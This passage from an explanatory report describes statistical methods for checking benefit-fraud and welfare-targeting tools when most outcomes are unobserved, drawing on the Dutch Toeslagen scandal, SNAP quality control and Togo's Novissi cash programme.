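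Most victims seem to have come under scrutiny without being selected by the model. An official count published in January 2024, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, covers about 80,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. About 5,400 of them were recognised victims, which is less than 30% of the 19,000 parents who had already received compensation by mid-2021. Without the model, some families would not have been checked, but the rule requiring full repayment for a small shortfall would have remained.

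### What a check of the labels would have found

The same count gives the outcomes of 26,054 checks on childcare benefit. Staff stopped the benefit in 39% of them, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. A tester who treated every stop or reduction as a wrong claim would have calculated the model's precision as 63%.

Other figures in the count make that hard to believe. Parents sent no evidence in response to 7,946 of the 18,306 letters that asked for it. In 6,699 of the 10,181 stops, staff had sent a letter but no reminder. Some of those parents may have replied in full and turned out not to qualify, but the law required a reminder before a stop if the reply was missing or incomplete. The totals also imply that at least 2,900 of the stopped claims ended with a final award above zero for the same year. Some of these stops may have been correct, because a parent may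 have qualified for only part of the year, but a stop did not mean that the parent was entitled to nothing for that year.

The file study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, supports the same conclusion. Of its 600 childcare applicants selected by the model, 221 did not reply fully, and 71 of those got a reminder. Sixty-seven of the 600 lodged an objection or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. People with a good case are more likely to object, so 46 out of 67 is not an error rate for the whole group. Staff passed only six of the study's 2,400 files to a fraud team. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, concluded that Toeslagen had built the model to find errors and then confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

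Toeslagen could have learned much of this early by drawing a few hundred closed files at random and giving them to a reviewer outside the team. The reviewer would first have established the facts, if necessary by phoning the childcare centre for a contract or proof of payment. This would have exposed the lost documents and many of the unanswered letters. The reviewer would then have worked out the amount due under the law and recorded any evidence of intent separately. A reviewer trained in the strict reading might still have approved a €10,000 repayment for a €50 shortfall, but writing both amounts side by side would at least have shown senior officials the rule's effect.

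Such a check has to be done while the evidence still exists. The 2024 study did not decide whether individual claims were correct, because the law and the available information might have changed since. Toeslagen evaluated the model while it was in use, but the Staatssecretaris van Financiën said these evaluations covered its technical operation, the handling of cases and the yield. As in the Robodebt pilot, the yield includes any benefits that were wrongly reclaimed.

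### Correcting for a reviewer who makes mistakes

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and a low error rate can still badly distort a test. Two numbers describe a reviewer's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of wrong claims that the reviewer calls wrong, and specificity, the share of correct claims that the reviewer calls correct.

Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 calls 10% of claims wrong. That 10% mixes real errors that the reviewer caught with correct claims that the reviewer misjudged:

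observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. At that rate, about 667 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and the reviewer catches 533 of them. The reviewer also labels 467 of the 9,333 correct claims as wrong, so nearly half of the 1,000 claims the reviewer labels wrong are correct.

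The effect on a tool's measured recall can be larger still. Suppose the same reviewer examines all 10,000 claims from the earlier example.

| | Claims | Actually wrong | Reviewer calls wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 180 | 585 |
| Recall | | 69% | 37% |

The tool looks much worse than it is because 441 of the 8,820 correct, unflagged claims (5%) are wrongly recorded as errors. Applying the correction to each row recovers the true error rates of 40% and 2%.

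The correction works only if the reviewer is equally accurate in both rows. A reviewer who knows that the tool flagged a claim may look harder for faults, so the agency should mix flagged and unflagged files and hide the flag. The result also depends heavily on specificity. With an observed rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the true rate is 10.3% if specificity is 0.98 and zero if it is 0.90. A negative result means at least one of the inputs is wrong, or the sample is too small. The formula corrects only the overall rate and cannot identify which 467 people the reviewer misjudged.

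### When nobody knows how accurate the reviewer is

The agency can estimate a reviewer's accuracy by having a better-informed panel decide some of the same files again. The panel needs evidence that the reviewer did not have, such as payroll or bank records, and should not see the reviewer's decision. It should also re-examine files on which ordinary reviewers agreed, since they may all have made the same mistake. About 200 correct claims are enough to measure a specificity of 95% to within roughly three percentage points. Measuring sensitivity takes a similar number of wrong claims, which are harder to find. The method assumes that the panel is right, or nearly so. A small agency can often afford such a panel, which is usually the best use of a limited budget.

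If no panel is available, two ordinary reviewers can judge the same files independently. Suppose each calls 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, with 60 claims in common. They then give the same verdict on 920 files, or 92%. But two people who each picked 100 claims at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. This suggests that the label depends a good deal on who reviews the file.

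High agreement between caseworkers is less informative than low agreement, because caseworkers can agree and still be wrong. Coston and colleagues distinguish reliability (getting the same result repeatedly) from validity (measuring the right thing). Two caseworkers who both wrongly treat a missing signature as grounds for full repayment will agree every time.

Latent class models are used to estimate reviewers' accuracy from how often they agree. The models treat the true status of each claim as unknown and find the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of verdicts. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies, which are too few to estimate them. Three reviewers give seven unknowns and seven frequencies, which is just enough. Two reviewers can also suffice if they both judge claims from two offices with different base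 rates, and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both offices.

These models usually assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. That assumption often fails in benefit offices, where reviewers read the same incomplete file and have had the same training. If three reviewers all miss wages that no document mentions, the model will classify the claim as correct. The calculation also requires many files and someone who knows the statistics, so a small agency will generally learn more by getting the payroll records for fifty claims.

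### Claims that nobody investigated

Even if every label from an investigation were correct, the claims that were never investigated would have no labels. In the 10,000-claim example, an agency that investigates only the flagged claims can conclude only that recall is between about 4% and 100%, the base rate between 4% and 94%, and the false positive rate between about 6% and 100%.

These bounds are wide because they are calculated without assumptions about the missing outcomes. The only way to narrow them without adding an assumption is to collect more data by checking a random sample of unflagged claims.

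### Comparing strict and lenient caseworkers

In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, using bail decisions as an example. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail only if a judge grants bail, so the most lenient judge has the most complete record of outcomes. A benefit office learns the outcome when a caseworker investigates a claim, so the strictest caseworker has the most complete record.

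Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 claims by rota. The strict one investigates 300 and finds 45 wrong. The lenient one investigates 100 and finds 20 wrong. The tester uses the tool to rank the strict caseworker's 300 investigated claims and keeps only the top 100. If 30 of these are wrong, the tool has found 10 more wrong claims than the lenient caseworker did with the same number of investigations. The comparison also suggests that the lenient caseworker missed at least about 25 wrong claims, since the strict one found 45 in a similar pile.

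This works only if the two caseworkers receive similar cases. Assigning cases by rota or by the last digit of the case number will usually achieve that, but assigning them by expertise will not. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that child-protection hotline staff on night or weekend shifts may also see different cases from their colleagues. The caseworkers must also be equally accurate once they have opened a claim, because otherwise the strict one may merely be quicker to find fault.

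The comparison tests the tool combined with the strict caseworker's first selection, not the tool alone. The tool might have given its highest scores to claims that neither caseworker opened, and contraction cannot show what investigating those claims would have found. Small samples also make the results unreliable, since a difference of 30 against 20 in samples of 100 could easily be chance. The method is usable in a national agency that allocates claims randomly among hundreds of caseworkers, but not in an office with four caseworkers, one of whom handles all the self-employed.

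### Limiting how different the other claims can be

Another approach is to assume that uninvestigated claims differ from investigated ones by no more than a stated amount. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* credits Rambachan and colleagues with a general framework of this kind, which bounds a tool's performance under different assumptions about how cases were selected.

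Suppose caseworkers had opened 500 of the 9,000 unflagged claims because of tips or routine reviews, and found that 20 of them, or 4%, were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 8,500. If caseworkers tend to open the more suspicious claims, the error rate among the rest should be no higher than 4%. In that case, the tool missed between 20 and 360 wrong claims, so its recall is between 53% and 95%. If the error rate among the rest could be as high as 8%, the lower bound on recall falls to 36%. The true recall in the example, 69%, is within both ranges.

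A stronger assumption, that outcomes are "missing at random", gives a single number. It means that, among claims with the same recorded characteristics, those that staff opened are no more likely to be wrong than those they did not open. Applying it to all 9,000 unflagged claims as one group gives an estimate of 360 missed claims and a recall of 53%, which is too low because the caseworkers had picked out suspicious claims. The assumption is plausible when staff choose claims using only information in the database, but it fails when they act on a phone call or a neighbour's tip that nobody entered. It also requires every kind of claim to have some chance of investigation, so it cannot help with groups that staff never check.

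The calculation with limits needs only a spreadsheet and a few hundred investigated claims that the tool did not flag, so even a small agency can do it. Justifying the limit is harder. The agency should choose it before seeing the result, ask experienced investigators whether it is realistic, and report how recall changes when the limit is doubled. If the tool is good enough only under the most favourable limit, the agency cannot tell from the old files whether the tool is good enough.

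### Comparing accuracy and fairness without all the outcomes

An agency may not need to know a tool's exact accuracy if it can show that another tool would be better regardless. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, whose latest draft dates from October 2026, develops a test for this. It measures accuracy by the share of people in each of two groups whom the tool misclassifies, and fairness by the difference between the shares of each group that it flags, which can be calculated without outcome data. The test checks whether there is any possible set of missing outcomes for which no alternative could beat the current tool. If there is none, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

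Missing outcomes can sometimes be too few to change which option makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool flags all 100 claims of a certain type, and staff have investigated 80 of them and found 70 correct and 10 wrong. Even if the other 20 were all wrong, only 30 of the 100 claims would be wrong, so flagging none of them would produce fewer mistakes than flagging them all. The replacement must also not widen the gap between the two groups, which may require changes elsewhere.

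This part of the method assumes nothing about how staff chose cases, but it treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. By that standard, the 1,000 flags in the earlier example would be worse than no flags, because only 40% of them are right. An agency that uses flags only to prompt a quick phone call may reasonably disagree. For other measures of accuracy and fairness, the method gives a definite answer only if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of claim has some chance of investigation. The software and the first applications to real data are still in development, so a small agency would need a specialist statistician to use the method now.

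### Using agreement among caseworkers

Experienced caseworkers never investigate some types of claim, so the records contain no outcomes for them. Statistical adjustment of the investigated cases cannot show what an investigation of these claims would have found. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the caseworkers' shared judgement as the label for such claims and recorded outcomes for the rest.

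Agencies seldom have two caseworkers assess the same file, so the method infers whether they would agree. It trains a model to predict caseworkers' decisions, then measures how much each caseworker's past decisions influence each prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction does not depend on just one or two caseworkers, the method assumes that caseworkers would agree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where an existing model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. That outcome did not fully capture some cases that staff considered high-risk, such as those where the family needed help but the child could safely stay at home. Adding the staff's consistent judgements significantly improved precision for those cases.

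The method needs a large archive that records who made each decision, which rules out most small offices. It also assumes that caseworkers who agree are right, which the data alone cannot confirm. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the resulting labels across demographic groups, but say this check is not conclusive. Toeslagen's staff worked under the same strict reading of the law until the end of 2019, so if they applied it consistently, the method would have accepted full repayment for a small shortfall as correct.

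## Estimating error rates from a small random sample

If nobody investigated the claims that a tool passed, an agency cannot tell from its old files how many were wrong. It can estimate the number by investigating a few hundred of those claims, chosen at random. Each claim has a known probability of selection, regardless of the tool's output or a caseworker's opinion, so the share of wrong claims in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all the claims the tool passed.

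### Drawing and deciding the cases

The agency starts with a complete list of decisions, including refusals and stopped payments, because a sample of payments will never contain someone who was wrongly refused. A computer then draws cases from the list at random. If a file is missing or a claimant is hard to reach, staff must not substitute another case, since the tool may do worst on those cases.

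Experienced staff decide each case from the facts and can ask for payslips or phone an employer. As in a review of old files, the agency mixes flagged claims with the others and hides the tool's output from the staff.

A second reviewer decides some of the cases independently, and a senior colleague or a lawyer settles disagreements. When errors are rare, the second reviewer should check every claim that the first reviewer calls wrong. If 6 of 300 unflagged claims are wrong, a reviewer who misjudges 5% of correct claims would report about 15 false errors in addition to the 6 real ones. But rechecking only the claims called wrong can only lower the error count, so the second reviewer should also check a random sample of the others.

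Reviewers will not be able to decide some cases, and the agency should report these as undecided. If reviewers find 6 of the 300 claims wrong and cannot resolve another 9, the error rate in the sample lies between 2% and 5%.

The United States runs large random checks on two benefits. For SNAP, state agencies draw about 50,000 participating households a year, interview them and examine their circumstances in detail, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The states also review a sample of households whose benefits were denied, suspended or terminated. Federal staff then review some of the same cases, as USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains. For unemployment insurance, trained investigators reconstruct samples of weekly payments and denied claims, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. The department reports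 that each state's yearly sample of paid claims is small, at 360 in the ten smallest states and 480 in the others. The US tax authority also audits some returns at random, and Sweden has checked benefit claims in a similar way.

### The TNO proposal

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied-research institute, want public bodies to do a random check before any live pilot of a risk model. In their hypothetical example, a welfare office wants a model to choose whom its inspectors visit. The office first draws 100 recipients at random, and inspectors investigate them in the usual way. Other inspectors then say which of the 100 they would have picked, and the office checks which ones the model would have scored as high risk. It can then count how many cases with problems each method would have found or missed, and how many people each would have investigated unnecessarily.

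The researchers argue mainly that the sample makes testing safer, because the office can find the model's faults before the model affects how anyone is treated. They also argue that the sample tests assumptions built into the old records. For instance, residents of one region may report their neighbours more often, which fills the training files with fraud cases from that region. The sample also supplies outcomes for comparing error rates between groups, and the office can collect a characteristic such as nationality for this test alone. The office can test its existing procedure on the same sample, so that a decision to reject the model is as well informed as a decision to adopt it. Staff can also use the test to consider whether the model should predict fraud at all, when many of the errors people make are misunderstandings of complicated rules.

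Random inspections have drawbacks. Inspectors may find less fraud for a while if their current selection method beats chance, which few offices have tested. Most welfare violations in the Netherlands are unintentional, so inspectors may find something on almost every visit and attribute this to their own intuition. They may also do random inspections less thoroughly because they expect to find nothing. Managers who are rewarded for quick gains have little reason to fund random inspections, and the people selected may feel that the state suspects them.

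That last burden can be heavier than stress. The TNO plan changes how the office selects people but not the consequences of an inspection. Under the rules Toeslagen applied until the end of 2019, a parent selected at random could have lost a year's childcare benefit over a €50 shortfall. In the American unemployment check, claimants who do not respond in full can have their benefits interrupted, according to WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit*. An agency can avoid much of this harm by starting with records it already holds, continuing payments during the review and sending reminders. It should also not count unanswered letters as errors, or it will repeat Toeslagen's mislabelling.

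### How many cases an agency needs

If reviewers check 300 random cases and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence, so for 100 cases with no errors the limit is about 3%.

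Estimating recall takes a larger sample, because only the wrong cases count towards it. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 500 cases contains about 10 wrong ones. If the tool flagged 7 of those 10, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The 100 inspections in the TNO example would be enough to show that a belief about the base rate was badly wrong, but too few to estimate recall well. The researchers make a similar point about a sample of 50. If 10% of recipients are breaking the rules, the sample gives the overall rate to within about 8 percentage points but contains only about five rule-breakers.

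In the 10,000-claim example, the agency has already investigated the 1,000 flagged claims and found 400 of them wrong, so it gains most by checking the other 9,000. Suppose it draws 300 of those at random and finds 6 wrong, or 2%. That suggests about 180 of the 9,000 are wrong, and that the tool caught 400 of 580 wrong claims, a recall of 69%. The 95% range for the error rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the tool may have missed as few as 66 wrong claims or as many as 387. Recall is then between 51% and 86%, whereas without the sample it could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%.

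| Unflagged claims checked | Found wrong | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 69% | 39% to 95% |
| 300 | 6 | 69% | 51% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 69% | 59% to 78% |
| 30, all from one small group | 1 | 57% | 21% to 98% |

The last row is for a group that accounts for a tenth of each total: 100 flagged claims, of which 40 are wrong, 900 unflagged claims, and 30 of the 300 claims in the sample. If one of the 30 is wrong, the group's recall remains almost unknown. If the true error rate is 2%, the agency will more often than not find no wrong claims among the 30, and the range for recall is then 28% to 100%. An agency whose sample is adequate for the whole caseload can therefore miss that the tool works much worse for, say, recent immigrants. To learn as much about the group as about the whole caseload, the agency would have to check about 300 of the group's own claims.

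The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP State Cost Shift Policy Leaves the Program's Existence to Chance* compares the SNAP error rate to an opinion poll because both have the same kind of margin of error. That margin matters more now that the rate affects how much states must pay. If 5.8% of payments were wrong, a simple random sample of 480 could put the rate anywhere from about 4% to 8%, so a state could appear to improve or worsen from year to year by chance.

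### Checking more cases where errors are likely

An agency can estimate the error rate more precisely from the same 300 checks by dividing the claims into groups (strata) and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged claims score just below the tool's cut-off and 100 of them are wrong, while 80 of the other 8,000 are wrong. The agency checks 100 claims from the first stratum and finds 10 wrong, then checks 200 from the second and finds 2 wrong.

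Each claim checked in the first stratum represents 10 claims, and each one in the second represents 40. Weighting the results gives the correct total of 10 × 10 + 2 × 40, or 180 missed claims. An analyst who forgot the weights would conclude from 12 errors in 300 checks that the tool had missed 360 claims, and would put recall at 53%.

The estimate is about as precise as one from 390 checks drawn evenly, and staff get twelve wrong claims to learn from instead of six. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large stratum, where the figure of 80 is based on two cases. Leaving that stratum out to save money would be a mistake, because the agency would then have to guess how many errors it contains.

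The same technique provides a large enough sample of a small group to judge the tool's effect on it. The TNO researchers caution that the agency is then inspecting people because of the group they belong to.

### Choosing the next case by what it will teach

Active testing also updates the selection as results come in. A guide model predicts the size of the tool's likely error on each unchecked case, and cases with larger predicted errors have a higher chance of being checked next. To correct for this, the estimate gives less weight to cases that had a higher chance of selection. Every unchecked case must keep some chance of selection, or testers will never find the errors that the guide model fails to predict.

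*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with cheap predictions of the right answers. The method looks for cases where those predictions are likely to misjudge the tool's error. In tests on four tables of numerical data and two sets of images, with 1,000 runs of 500 labels each, it generally gave more accurate estimates than random sampling. An older active method did worse than random sampling on the images, probably because its guide model predicted the errors poorly. An agency new to these methods could therefore adopt a complicated design and get a worse estimate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial safeguard, a running estimate of how well active testing is working on the problem at hand.

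Benefit office staff also cannot wait for each result before opening the next file, because an investigation can take weeks. They would have to choose cases in batches, and for most offices two or three fixed strata will be easier to run and explain.

### Prediction-powered inference

A model can also help after the draw. Suppose a language model reads all 10,000 claims and gives an opinion on each. Its opinions are cheap but biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the random check to measure that bias and subtract it:

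estimate = model's average over all cases + average of (reviewer's answer − model's answer) on the checked cases

An answer is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the first average over the unchecked cases only, which makes little difference when the checked cases are few. In that version the variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random draw to another, is:

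variance = variance of (reviewer − model) / number checked + variance of model's answers / number unchecked

The 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With thousands of unchecked cases, the second term of the variance is tiny, so precision depends mostly on how consistently the model's answers track the reviewers'.

Suppose reviewers check 500 of the 10,000 claims, drawn at random, with these results.

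| | Model says wrong | Model says correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says wrong | 22 | 4 | 26 |
| Reviewer says correct | 13 | 461 | 474 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

Reviewers find errors in 5.2% of the sampled claims, while the model flags 7.0% as wrong, so the model's rate is 1.8 percentage points too high. The model flags 722 of the other 9,500 claims, or 7.6%. Subtracting the 1.8 points gives an estimated error rate of 5.8%. This is higher than the reviewers' 5.2% because the sample happened to contain a smaller share of flagged claims than the rest of the caseload.

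The variance of the differences is 0.0337 and the variance of the model's answers is 0.0702. Dividing the first by 500 and the second by 9,500 and adding the results gives 0.000075, which corresponds to a range of plus or minus 1.7 points. The reviewers' answers alone would give plus or minus 1.9. Adding the model's answers therefore narrows the range about as much as 160 extra checks would, a useful but modest gain.

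### Why a poor model does not bias the estimate

Because the agency drew the checked cases at random, the model's average error on them differs only by chance from its average error on all cases. If the model labelled every claim as wrong, its average would be 100% and the correction would be minus 94.8 points, which brings the estimate back to the reviewers' 5.2%. Labelling each claim by coin toss would not bias the estimate either, but it would widen the range to plus or minus 4.9 points.

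The model must not be trained on the claims in the random check. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this reuse "double-dipping" in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* and show on housing-price data that it makes the ranges too narrow. A model looks more accurate on cases it has already seen, so the correction comes out too small.

A model that is useful for choosing cases can still make this estimate less precise. If the risk tool's own flags were used as the model's answers, a typical sample of 500 would include 30 false positives and 9 false negatives. The range would be plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the reviewers alone.

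The remedy is to multiply the model's answers by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. A weight of 0 removes the model's answers from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The best weight for the risk tool's flags is about 0.36, which narrows the range to plus or minus 1.8 points. For the language model, the best weight is about 0.59, and the range becomes plus or minus 1.4 points.

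Song and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long known the original formula as the difference estimator and the weighted one as a form of regression estimator. The SNAP check uses the same idea. The calculation in the federal regulation (eCFR) combines the state's findings on its full sample with federal findings on part of that sample. State reviewers take the place of the model, and federal reviewers provide the reference answers.

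### When the model saves little

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) derived a limit on how many checks any such correction can save when both the low-cost answers and the true ones are yes or no. However many low-cost answers the agency collects, they increase the effective number of checks by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − correlation²), where the correlation is between those answers and the true ones. With 300 checks, the effective number is at most 400 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 1,580 at a correlation of 0.9.

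Dorner and colleagues also considered using a model to judge whether another model's decisions are right. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, it can at best halve the number of human checks needed. The tool in the 10,000-claim example classifies 92.2% of claims correctly, so a language model would have to judge those decisions correctly more than 92.2% of the time to cut the checks by more than half. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues saw larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

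*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weighted method can do worse than the reviewers' answers alone when the agency has to estimate the best weight from the same very small sample. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between the model's predictions and the reviewers' answers exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 cases and 0.14 for 50. On protein data with 20 labels, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the sample in half and using each half to set the weight for the other corrects this overconfidence but requires a somewhat better model.

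Other recent comparisons are encouraging, but their tasks were very different from benefit decisions. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and another correction method on four collections of short English or German texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small number of expert labels alone did. The second method usually did better, but less consistently. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a language model's sensitivity and specificity on a small checked set, then uses the model's labels on a large one, while limiting the risk of wrongly declaring that a system meets its target. All these methods assume that the checked answers are correct.

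### Limiting how many errors escape review

A random check estimates how often a tool errs over some period. An agency may also want to control how many errors get through while the tool is running. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. They use "auditing" to mean that an expert reviews a single decision and corrects it if necessary.

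Each decision comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, and a random share of the rest. Suppose the agency will tolerate 10% of the tool's errors escaping review, spot-checks one in ten of the confident decisions, and uses a step size of 0.02 to adjust the threshold. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by 0.16, because that error probably represents about nine other undetected ones. When an expert finds an error in a decision below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.002. Over time, these adjustments bring the share of errors that escape review to 10%.

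The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, though poor scores lead to more reviews. With the settings above, the expected share of errors that escape review differs from 10% by at most 60 divided by the number of errors. That is one percentage point after 6,000 errors but ten points after 600, so a small agency with few errors gets a weak guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues offer another version for rare errors, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. This standard is much looser, because if only 5% of decisions are wrong, an agency can meet a 5% limit without reviewing anything.

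In tests on unsafe chatbot responses, interview transcripts, news articles and images, the share of errors missed was generally close to the target. In one of the two collections of chatbot responses, two of the method's three versions missed slightly too many. Errors made up 30% and 21% of cases in those two collections, and are likely to be much rarer in many benefit programmes. The method also assumes that the expert is always right.

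### Errors that no formula can correct

A bigger sample or a better model makes an estimate more precise but does not correct for a biased draw. Suppose 30 of the 300 people drawn never respond, and 5 of the other 270 claims are wrong. Ignoring the missing people gives a recall of 71%. If 6 of the 30 missing claims were also wrong, recall would be 55%. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of an answer being missing depends on the answer itself, every method they tried was biased, including the plain average of the checked cases.

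Officials can also bias a check on purpose. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that states had weakened the check on SNAP, the federal food assistance program, by using outside consultants and error review committees. Any agency whose budget depends on its error rate has a motive to argue for a lower error count, which is a good reason to let someone outside the agency make the final decision on disputed cases.

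Mistakes that reviewers share with the tool are harder to detect. If 100 of the unflagged claims leave out wages that appear in no document, reviewers will miss them too, and checking more files will only narrow the range around an estimate that is 100 too low. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes comparing several imperfect sources instead of relying on human reference answers. This method assumes that the sources' errors are independent after accounting for features such as case difficulty. The paper recommends human checks where that assumption is doubtful and an agency can get them.

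A sample of claims leaves out eligible people who never made a claim, and weighting cannot correct for their absence because they had no chance of being selected. Estimating their number requires a sample of households.

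## Household surveys as the check on welfare targeting

Many governments have no record of what most people earn. Small farmers and street traders have no payslips, so a ministry that wants to pay the poorest households has to estimate who they are. The usual tool is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as its roof, its livestock and the number of children. To test the formula, the state can interview a random sample of households, measure how well off each one is, and compare the results with the households the formula selected. A sample drawn from the whole population includes people who never applied.

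### How a survey produces an error rate

Most of these surveys measure consumption, the total value of what a household uses. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, explains that people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings. Measuring consumption is slow. For a national survey in 2018–19, Togo's statistics institute randomly selected 540 of the country's roughly 6,000 census areas, then 12 households in each. Each interview took about three hours and covered more than 200 items of food and other spending.

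The tester then runs the tool on the same households. Leaving out a poor household is an exclusion error, and letting in a better-off one is an inclusion error. Suppose 290 of 1,000 households are poor and the programme can pay 290 households. If the tool picks 136 of the poor households, it misses 154, so its exclusion error rate is 53%. The other 154 places go to better-off households, so the inclusion error rate, as a share of the 290 recipients, is also 53%. Some researchers divide by all 710 better-off households instead, which gives an inclusion error rate of 22%.

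Error rates also depend on the budget. A lottery that paid 290 households would miss 71% of the poor, while one that paid 40% of all households would miss 60%. Missing half of the poor is therefore a better result for a small programme than for a large one. If the programme could pay only 145 households, even a perfect tool would miss half of the 290 poor households.

### What counts as poor

A tool can predict one measure of poverty well and another badly. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) used phone records from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo to predict several kinds of hardship. The correlation between the predictions and survey answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of household assets, from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption and from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security.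 For income it was close to zero. A tool that predicts assets reasonably well could therefore be of little use to a ministry trying to identify people who are short of food.

The test should also use the population that the programme will serve. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for assets was 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples but 0.32 to 0.37 among rural households. Part of the national correlation comes from distinguishing towns from villages, which does not help a programme that pays only villagers.

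### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, a cash programme for people whose work had stopped in the pandemic lockdowns. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth. The government therefore used the voter register, which listed occupations, and paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. People registered and received the money by mobile phone.

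The government and the charity GiveDirectly then extended the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small districts), with enough money for 29% of the people who registered there. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to choose the recipients, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They ranked the cantons by wealth estimated from satellite images. Within the cantons, a machine-learning model used records of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments to rank phone subscribers. To train and test the model, interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers in September 2020 and obtained 8,915 usable interviews.

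The interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone, so the researchers used a proxy means test as the reference. They also simulated a national programme with 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey, this time using measured consumption as the reference. Both tests measured how well each method identified the poorest 29%. The table gives the exclusion errors.

| Who gets the money | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
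|---|---|---|
| Poorest subscribers according to the phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Subscribers who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Households with the fewest assets | 70% | 46% |
| Poorest households according to a proxy means test | not tested | 37% |
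| Winners of a lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model missed more than half of the poor, but in the rural programme it did better than every alternative tested. Extending the Lomé rule to the countryside would have done worse than choosing recipients by lottery. Nationally, paying farm workers would have done slightly better than the phone model, and a proxy means test would have done best. Togo could not have used that test in 2020 because nobody had collected the necessary information on every household.

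The phone model reduced exclusion errors in the rural programme by 13–21% compared with choosing by district. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, gives the range as 4–21%, but the 4% comes from the national simulation.

The rural figures are checked against a weaker reference than the national ones. The proxy means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, but a version built for rural households explained only 17%. The test's errors make the phone model look worse than it is if they are unrelated to how people use their phones, and better than it is if the model makes the same errors. Only 35% of the people whose numbers the researchers drew completed the interview. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of subscriber who rarely responded, which corrects for differences that show up in phone records but not for others.

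### People the phone model never scored

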